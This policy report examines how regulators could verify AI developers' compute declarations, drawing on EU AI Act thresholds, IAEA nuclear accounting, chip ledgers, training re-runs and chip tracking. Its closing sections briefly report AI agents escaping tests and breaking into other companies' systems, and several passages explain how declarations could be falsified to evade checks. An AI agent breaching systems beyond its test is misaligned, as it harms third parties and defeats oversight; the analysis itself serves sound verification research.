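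Federal agencies' AI inventories, which Congress had put into statute, outlasted the order. A president can't repeal a statute alone, and that matters more for compute reporting than for a one-off disclosure because officials learn to spot an implausible declaration by comparing it with earlier ones. Companies also have little reason to build an accurate accounting system for a duty that may disappear after the next election.

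The durability of a statute is also a drawback, because it can keep a compute threshold in force after the threshold has stopped making sense. To address this, the American order directed the Commerce Department to update its thresholds. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power, but it has made little difference so far.

### How well compute tracks capability

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) included Alibaba's QwQ-32B among several noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. QwQ-32B has only 32 billion parameters. Even if Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the most in any of the Commission's worked examples, the formula would give 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model was therefore below the European threshold, unless its later training used an unusually large amount of compute.

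One possible reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, receives a score and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The Commission counts the compute used for this, but the simple formula can miss much of it. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 2 trillion of them. Training on those 2 trillion takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating all 10 trillion takes another 8 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. A developer that entered only the 2 trillion tokens in the formula would leave out more than 60 percent of the total.

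Hardware records can largely solve that accounting problem. A harder problem arises if a little reinforcement learning improves a model more than the same compute would in ordinary training. Two models with equal compute totals could then differ greatly in capability, and even a careful count would not reveal the difference.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, creates a larger gap. The small model acquires some of the large model's abilities with little compute. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model trains on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which a 400-billion-parameter model generated privately for this purpose. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the synthetic data takes 0.8 × 10^24, so the developer declares 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold. The total would be 3.9 × 10^25 if the developer also had to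 count the large model's training.

The Commission had practical reasons to exclude the parent model's compute. A developer that distills another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute that company used, and counting it could put the heaviest duties on hundreds of small models that are far from the frontier. But the exclusion means that a capable distilled model can stay below the threshold even when its developer has counted everything honestly.

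Users can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens in reply to a question, it uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If it reasons through 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 100 times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. The training total does not include any of this compute, however much customers use.

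### Which way should the threshold move?

These weaknesses suggest that a fixed threshold is too high, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. Yet many critics who call the European threshold outdated worry that it covers too many models.

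The disagreement is partly about which of two purposes the threshold should serve, and a single number can't serve both for long. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. On this view the threshold should rise too, or it will cover models that are several years behind the frontier. But someone concerned about a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, has no reason to raise the threshold when better models appear, because the older models are as dangerous as before and each year more developers can afford to train similar ones.

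Bommasani and colleagues defend thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary", and recommend that policymakers decide what a threshold is for before choosing one, revise it regularly, and replace compute with another measure if necessary. Defenders can also point out that exceeding a threshold only brings closer scrutiny. In the EU, a developer can use test results to show that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

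This addresses the complaint about harmless models above the threshold better than the complaint about dangerous ones below it. Developers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, but nobody has to report an unusually capable model trained with little compute. The Commission, or the scientific panel that can alert it, has to discover such a model itself, probably after its release.

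The alternatives to measuring compute have problems too. A law could count users, but a model has none until its release. A law could instead use scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, which are closer to what legislators care about, but those scores are available late in development and depend on the tester's prompts and tools. A developer that wanted to stay below a limit could also choose a test on which its model did badly. Compute is a poorer guide to danger than a good test would be, but inspectors can compare a declared figure with the number of chips a company had and how long they ran.

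## Nuclear material accounting and its use for checking compute declarations

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promised not to build any. They keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have spent decades comparing those accounts with the material physically present. Several researchers want similar accounts for AI chips. The nuclear precedent is mixed, because inspectors have been good at checking declared material but missed a weapons programme that Iraq had not declared.

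### Balancing the books

A nuclear plant takes stock at the start and end of each accounting period and calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and measures 302 kg at the end, 8 kg are unaccounted for.

Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that these amounts allow for manufacturing losses and are not the minimum needed for a chain reaction. In 1977, advisers proposed these amounts along with targets for how quickly and reliably inspectors should detect a loss and how often they could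 raise a false alarm. The advisers called all of these numbers provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

Measurement error makes the targets hard to meet at large plants. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its yearly balance is typically off by 1 percent, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. To limit false alarms to one in every 20 years without theft, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg. They would then raise the alarm in about 6 percent of years when somebody took 8 kg, or one significant quantity, compared with 5 percent of years when nothing was stolen.

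Monthly balances would help against a sudden theft, because 1 percent of a month's plutonium is less than 7 kg. But someone who took 700 grams a month would still have enough for a bomb within a year. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* concludes that governments should forbid such plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurances against diversion.

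The IAEA therefore combines the arithmetic with physical checks. Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, measure some of them independently, and compare the results with the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. They also use seals and cameras. An intact seal indicates that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors do not need to measure its contents again. A camera can record somebody removing fuel while the inspectors are away.

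### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's declared nuclear material was under IAEA safeguards and appeared to be in order. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Overhead images from governments led them to an army barracks, where they looked for equipment that Iraq had moved from another site. Iraq obstructed them, then in July 1991 admitted enriching uranium, which it said was for peaceful purposes. It denied any work on weapons until mid-October, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

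In 1995, after General Hussein Kamel left the country, Iraqi officials said he had started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, with a deadline of April 1991 for the first part. Air raids stopped the work in January 1991. The IAEA judged that the programme would have involved a "blatant and readily detectable violation". Accounting could probably have exposed this plan, but the discovery would have been much less useful if Iraq had already built a weapon. Accounting could not have exposed the separate enrichment programme, because the material in that programme had never been in the accounts.

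As far as inspectors could tell, Iraq's declaration had been correct, but it was far from complete. The IAEA later wrote in its Bulletin that not looking for undeclared activities had been a mistake of "the whole community". The agency's governing board concluded in the early 1990s that the agency already had the right and the duty to check that declarations were complete. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in the states that adopt it.

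The difference appears in the agency's yearly findings. For 2006, it concluded that declared material had stayed in peaceful use in 78 states that had full safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. It did not conclude that those states had declared everything. The Acronym Institute reproduces the finding for Iran, where declared material was also in peaceful use but questions remained about whether everything had been declared.

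Inspectors faced the same problem in South Africa after its weapons program had ended. In 1993 the country announced that it had built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991, as a former inspector recounts in a report by the peace research institute SIPRI (2023). To verify that account, inspectors had to consider whether there had been more nuclear material than South Africa admitted.

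### A ledger for chips

An AI developer could keep similar accounts in chip-hours. Suppose it has 100,000 chips in one data centre and declares the following for a 30-day month:

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72 |
| Declared training | 40 |
| Serving users | 20 |
| Idle or under repair | 8 |
| Unexplained | 4 |

At the peak speed and 40 percent utilisation of the earlier training example, the unexplained hours are enough for

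4,000,000 × 3,600 × 0.40 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is over half the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, so a second month with the same gap would bring the total above it.

The chip ledger is in one respect easier to check than the plutonium account. A 1 percent error over a year would leave 8.6 million chip-hours in doubt, enough compute to reach about 1.2 times the EU threshold. The same percentage error at the plutonium plant would be large enough to hide ten significant quantities. This advantage shrinks as data centres grow, and with a million chips, 1 percent would be enough for 12 threshold-sized runs a year.

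*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes this kind of compute accounting. A data centre would keep a registry of what its chips did, let a verifier check it, and show that too few chip-hours remained unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into three tasks, much as the IAEA does: checking that declared uses are accurate, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

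A dishonest developer could hide 4 million unexplained hours by reporting 12 million idle hours instead of 8 million, or by claiming that its declared training took longer than it did. An inspector therefore has to test every entry, even when the totals add up. The proposed tests differ in how much they would reveal about the developer's business and in how close they are to being ready for use.

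| Check | Secrets it could expose | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and sales records | Number of chips, suppliers, expansion plans | Some export records; a general registry is only a proposal |
| Reports from cloud providers | Who rents how much computing | US export rule in force since November |
| Power measurements | Timing and rough size of training runs | Meters exist, but no proven way to identify the work |
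| Network taps | Potentially the model, data and code | Needs suitable devices and methods of analysis |
| Re-running parts of training | Model, data and code, unless a trusted facility protects them | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
| Operation counts on the chip | Little, if the chip keeps the details private | A design proposal |
| Location checks | Where the chips are | Nvidia's software covers more than 100,000 chips |

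### Counting chips and their owners

The number of chips, the first line of the ledger, is the easiest to compare with outside evidence because suppliers have their own sales records. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports recommendations that chip makers and sellers declare every transfer, and that an international registry record an identifier built into each chip. If a developer declared 100,000 chips but its suppliers had delivered 120,000, the inspector would know to ask about the other 20,000. The comparison would not show how the developer used any of the chips.

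Chips can also change hands after the sale. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said some firms had rented space in local data centres, imported AI chips and later re-exported them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), his government plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips) they import. An import count alone would not reveal a re-export, so inspectors would have to return and count the chips again.

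The Malaysian duty will apply only to chips under US export controls. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), an analyst explains that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers and that firms renting out only space and power may not know who uses the chips. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

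### Cloud providers as second reporters

When a developer rents chips, the provider has its own record of the rental and usually no reason to hide it. An inspector could compare that record with the developer's ledger, much as a tax authority compares an employee's return with the employer's payroll. This would expose a developer that left a rented cluster out of its ledger. It would not help with developers that own their data centres, and a developer that rented from ten small providers might escape notice unless somebody added up the providers' reports.

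The United States has begun to use providers this way for export control. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked data centres combined, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting work between them.

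The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate in the ledger example, 750 chips could perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU's threshold for a model.

Suppliers should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Withholding evidence therefore counts against the party that could supply it, just as missing data counts against American power plants.

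This rule still falls short of compute accounting because it governs who gets computing power, and a provider can comply without knowing whether its customer trained a model or ran a website. It is also too new for anyone to know how well it works. Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### Power meters and network cables

Electricity use is a good test of the "idle" line. Suppose a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.2 kilowatts when running and 0.3 when idle. If the 8 million chip-hours recorded as idle were really spent on training, the data centre would use 7.2 million kilowatt-hours more than the ledger implied. That is roughly a tenth of the month's total, so the difference would show on the utility's meter.

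The meter is much less useful for finding out how many chips there are or what they are doing. Responding to Malaysia's plan, the technology site Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone. If a chip might draw between 0.7 and 1.4 kilowatts, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts could have anything from about 71,000 to 143,000 chips. Training and serving users can also take similar amounts of power. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to use power readings to distinguish the two if a determined government were trying to hide the difference, though possibly feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

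A device on the network cables could detect more. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips keep exchanging updates to the model, while a chip answering a user's question sends out only text. Baker and colleagues describe taps that would intercept this traffic and compare it with the declared work. The traffic may contain the model itself, so both the developer and the inspector would have to vet the device and keep the analysis confidential. Someone still has to design suitable taps and develop a way to show that a cluster did only what its owner claimed.

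Scher and Thiergart would rather limit the traffic than read it. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to everything outside the group. The slow connection could carry answers to users, but it would keep the chips from taking part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the data centre but would never have to see the code. Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology.

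A weakness is that the restricted chips could still generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first stage of training but acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover later stages and everyday use of models.

### Re-running parts of the training

An inspector who doubts the log of a training run could check it by repeating part of the run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system around this idea. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters that inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about every training run to prove which run had produced each snapshot. Inspectors would monitor chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

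The snapshots can also help detect undeclared training, because a snapshot that matches no declared run is a sign of an undeclared one. The inspector does not need many snapshots. If the 4 million unexplained hours in the example were a secret training run, 60 snapshots from random chips at random hours would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one from it. The number needed depends on the share of chip-hours that went to the secret run, and hardly at all on whether the data centre has 10,000 chips or a million.

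The inspector can check that a snapshot came from the declared run by starting from an earlier snapshot, repeating the training between the two and comparing the result with the later snapshot. Suppose the developer divides its 40 million chip-hours of declared training into 10,000 equal segments. Re-running 60 of them would take 240,000 chip-hours, which is 0.6 percent of the original and would occupy 333 chips for a month.

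The results will not match perfectly. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different random starting values end with different but equally valid parameters, so a verifier can't just train the model again and compare. Starting from a saved snapshot removes that problem, but small differences remain because, as *OVIG* (2026) explains, exact repetition is hard in systems tuned for speed. The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and a dishonest developer can try to stay within the accepted margin. In theory, a developer could instead prove cryptographically that it did the computation as claimed, but *OVIG* considers such proofs still too resource-intensive for routine use on large models.

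Recent tests are encouraging but small. Liu (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combined quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands that the trainer repeat part of the training. The method added little work for the trainer on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model in the compute example is 200 times the size of the largest model tested, and no published test appears to have involved a developer with billions of dollars at stake and a team working to deceive the verifier.

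An inspector who repeats a developer's calculations can confirm all of them and still miss chip time that was wasted or diverted. If the chips could train at 40 percent of peak speed but the developer declares 36, training that needs 36 million chip-hours will appear to need 40 million, leaving 4 million free for other uses. To detect this, the inspector has to know how fast the training should have run. Baker and colleagues list determining that speed as an open problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

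This check requires the most sensitive material of any, because the verifier needs the model, the data and the code, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues propose running the tests on small clusters that both sides can physically secure, but someone would first have to build them. Rival governments may find this very hard to arrange, while a national regulator could at least send its inspectors to work inside the developer's building.

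### Chips that report on themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip to record the computation used in training. When the chip passed on an intermediate result, the processor would attach a receipt stating how many operations had gone into it. An inspector could add up the receipts from the model's random initial weights onward to get the total for the finished model, without asking the developer how heavily it had used its chips. The processors would need detailed records to avoid counting the same work twice.

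This would measure training compute most directly, if the hardware could be trusted. A chip without the secure processor would produce no receipts, and an owner who broke into the processor could forge them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues see severe security problems with on-chip features, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and say owners might have to replace insecure chips.

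It is simpler to check where a chip is than what it does. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, but someone who extracted the key could reply from another place.

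Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already has software for this. Its Fleet Intelligence tool estimates a chip's location from server data and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the company said specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the one developer in the ledger example has. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites, but has not announced any penalty for those who refuse to comply.

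TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the number of chips Fleet Intelligence covers does not show how well it prevents smuggling. Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity is available for the two newest generations but not for the older Hopper chips, which include the H100. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it, since a company can rent a chip in another country without importing anything.

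### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have been working since May 2025 on the Chip Security Act, a bill to prevent the smuggling of AI chips to China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. Later that month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0.

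The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose location signals, periodic inspections or statements from companies. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that it could accept existing business practices and waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness. If the department chose company statements, the law would create another declaration to check. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection is sound, and air monitoring has a similar problem, since American air pollution is slightly worse on days when people know that nobody is measuring it.

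The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia later decided to require its own tracking software abroad, which makes Foster's account more believable, but smugglers may be able to defeat a tool that works for cooperative customers.

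By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Even if it passes, it will cover only the location of exported chips and will not require American developers to account for the chips they use in the United States.

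### Finding what nobody declared

Even a perfect ledger for every known data centre would not reveal forbidden work at a hidden site, which was the problem in Iraq. Hidden sites are a serious possibility because developers can now spread a training run over several places. Scher and Thiergart mention collections of about 5,000 chips each that could together train a large model. At the rate in the example, one such site alone could reach the EU threshold in about two months. Because few companies make advanced chips, Scher and Thiergart would track the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

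In Iraq, overhead images and a defecting general revealed more than the nuclear material accounts did. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six "layers" of verification for AI. These three need little new technology, and whistleblower programmes are closer to ready than any of the devices. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

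The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines to people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The reward would apply only to breaches of export controls, so an engineer who reported a false compute declaration would not receive it.

### How far the analogy holds

It is doubtful that AI chips can be controlled like plutonium. Governments closely supervise the few large plutonium plants, whereas private companies own enormous numbers of AI chips and regard much of what they do with them as a trade secret. The IAEA can also rely on a treaty that states chose to join, while no comparable agreement obliges anyone to open a data centre to inspectors.

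Chips have many harmless uses. The new American export rule had to exempt the systems that recommend products and posts online, because they use the same hardware. The IAEA manages to distinguish peaceful uses of uranium from weapons work, but it has the advantage of a stable estimate of how much material is dangerous. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a gap in reported chip-hours that is too small to matter this year may be large enough to matter in three years.

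Another difference is that chip-hours cannot be stored. An inspector who doubts last year's plutonium figure can weigh the plutonium again if it is still there, but can check last year's chip-hours only against logs, bills, snapshots and people's memories.

These objections are strongest against a treaty between rival powers. Most of the proposals assume an adversary with the resources of a government, and Baker and colleagues expect that such an adversary could get around the technical checks until much more research is done. A regulator that supervises companies in its own country has an easier task because it can obtain purchase records and cloud invoices by law, visit data centres without notice and question employees under oath. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often make up for technology that does not yet exist.

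Such a regulator could start a rough ledger now, although it might have to accept an error of several percent. It would need to decide in advance which records developers must keep, because investigators cannot later recover a power reading or snapshot that nobody saved during training.

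## The EU AI Act's logs and documentation, and the first information requests

The European Union's AI Act already specifies some of the records that companies must keep for investigators. But its logging rule covers AI products in use, not the training of models, and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models must separately document their models and, if a model poses systemic risk, report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers two rounds of questions, but it does not appear to have fined anyone.

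### Two sets of duties

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that ranks job applicants | The language model behind a chatbot |
| Records | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Technical documentation, which the Commission can request |
| Incident reports | Mostly to national authorities | To the AI Office, for models with systemic risk |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
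| Main enforcer | National authorities | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission |

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as hiring or policing, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. In July 2026 the EU postponed the logging duty through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. Earlier guides often give the original start date of August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the two new dates, the later of which is for AI built into regulated products.

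The EU delayed the duty partly because the authorities were not ready to enforce it. The preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards were late and national supervision was taking longer than expected to set up.

### What a log must contain

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people notice when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, help the maker follow its performance after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation.

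The Act sets minimum log contents for only one category of AI systems, those that identify people remotely from physical features such as their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

For other high-risk systems, the Act does not specify which data to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that the choice should depend on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One logs every score and the version of the model that produced it, while the other logs only errors and the times recruiters used the program. An investigator could reconstruct how the first program ranked a rejected applicant, but not how the second did. The delayed technical standards may narrow this choice.

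Even a detailed log can miss a serious mistake. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people and software work together, for instance when nobody is sure who should check a result. A log might show that a recruiter approved 300 rankings in an afternoon, but not whether she read any of the applications. Recording more of her work would give an investigator better evidence but leave her with less privacy.

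Article 19 requires makers to keep logs for at least six months, according to the text published online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. American brokers, by comparison, must keep business messages for at least three years. A rejected job applicant who complains after eight months may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs. The Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an authority could argue that six months is too short for hiring software, but the company initially decides how long to keep the logs.

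The duty also covers only logs the maker controls. If an employer runs the software on its own servers, the maker may have no logs, and the investigator will have to ask the employer.

The Act handles claims of exemption better than New York's bias audit law. It makes an exception for products that have a purpose on the high-risk list but do not pose a significant risk. A maker that relies on this exception must write down its reasons, which authorities can ask to see, and register the product in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified the database entry but kept the registration duty. Authorities will therefore have a list of companies that consider themselves exempt, which New York lacks, although companies that ignore the law will not be on it.

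### Documentation and incident reports for models

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, the origin of its training data, the compute and time used for training, and its known or estimated energy use. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

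An inspector can check some of these figures against one another. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 25.3 million chip-hours to train. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, training would use about 30 million kilowatt-hours. If the developer declared only a third of its compute, the energy figure would look far too high unless the developer lowered it too. Both figures come from the developer, so the inspector would still need the electricity supplier's records to verify them. Annex XI does not require a log of every job on the developer's chips, so an inspector may be unable to tell whether the developer has labelled training as an experiment.

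Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay under Article 55. As Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) explains, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
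- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition fits a medical error more easily than an AI agent's escape from a test. If an agent entered another company's network, copied a few passwords and did no other damage, its developer could honestly doubt that the harm was serious. Yet the AI Office would want to know about the escape, because the next one might do more damage.

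Most of the relevant developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet these duties. Signatories commit to reporting safety incidents and taking corrective measures. A developer that refuses to sign can comply in another way, but the Commission must take account of commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can do

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on developers' cooperation. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission had not gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company about it. The British government's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly.

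The European Commission can now demand documents and access. The detailed rules for testing models came into force on 10 August. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its parameters and the computers that run it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and prepare the model for them.

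The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must declare their interests. The developer can object that an expert does not meet the criteria, but it does not choose who tests it, unlike the factories in Gujarat before the reform.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the market. In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

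Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

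These rules do not expressly let the AI Office visit a model developer's premises. The Omnibus does mention on-site inspections of companies behind the AI *systems* the office supervises, such as a chatbot built on its developer's own model. An official who doubted a model developer's compute figures would therefore have to rely mainly on documents and remote access, even though chips are easiest to count in the data centre.

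### Simple requests and false answers

The AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it does and its answer is incorrect or misleading, according to Mondaq. The AI Office can also request information through a formal decision, in which case the company can be fined for an incomplete answer too.

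However, the letters concerned models, and Article 91 of the AI Act, which covers such requests, does not distinguish between the two kinds. Under it, the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A developer that ignored a letter because of the word "simple" would take a considerable risk, although its lawyers could argue that the title suggested a voluntary request. A developer can have lawyers answer for it but remains fully responsible for what they write.

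The possible fine for a false answer is large enough that a company may do better to answer honestly even if it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose an honest answer would cost a company with a turnover of €20 billion about €20 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the company expected the maximum fine of €600 million for lying, it would do better to tell the truth if it thought the chance of being caught and fined was above about 3 percent.

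The threat is weaker when the truth would reveal a serious breach. If an honest answer brought a €600 million fine for the breach on top of the €20 million in other costs, honesty would benefit the company only if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 51 percent. That figure assumes a second €600 million fine for the lie, but Article 101 does not make clear whether the ceiling applies to each violation separately. If one ceiling covers both, a company already facing the maximum for the breach would risk no larger fine by lying. Lower fines for developers that confess, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend, would reduce this problem.

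### The letters of August 2026

Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, dates the first letters to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said one set of letters went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and another to about 20 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq puts the second group at more than 30, but cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives that figure as the total for both groups.

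The first group had to explain how they protected their models, had outside experts test them and monitored them after release. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside testing should work. The second group had to explain how they complied with copyright law and to provide summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

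Officials could find the second group because the summaries have to be public. Anyone who knows that a company offers a general-purpose model can look for its summary, much as researchers can look for missing results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The letters came about three weeks after the AI Office gained its powers, while the FDA took years to start sending notices regularly. A company could still reply with a misleading summary, and outsiders would find it difficult to check its training data.

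Incidents are harder to find because there is no public list of the ones that developers should have reported. In late July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about hacking incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. AI models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, most prominently Hugging Face's.

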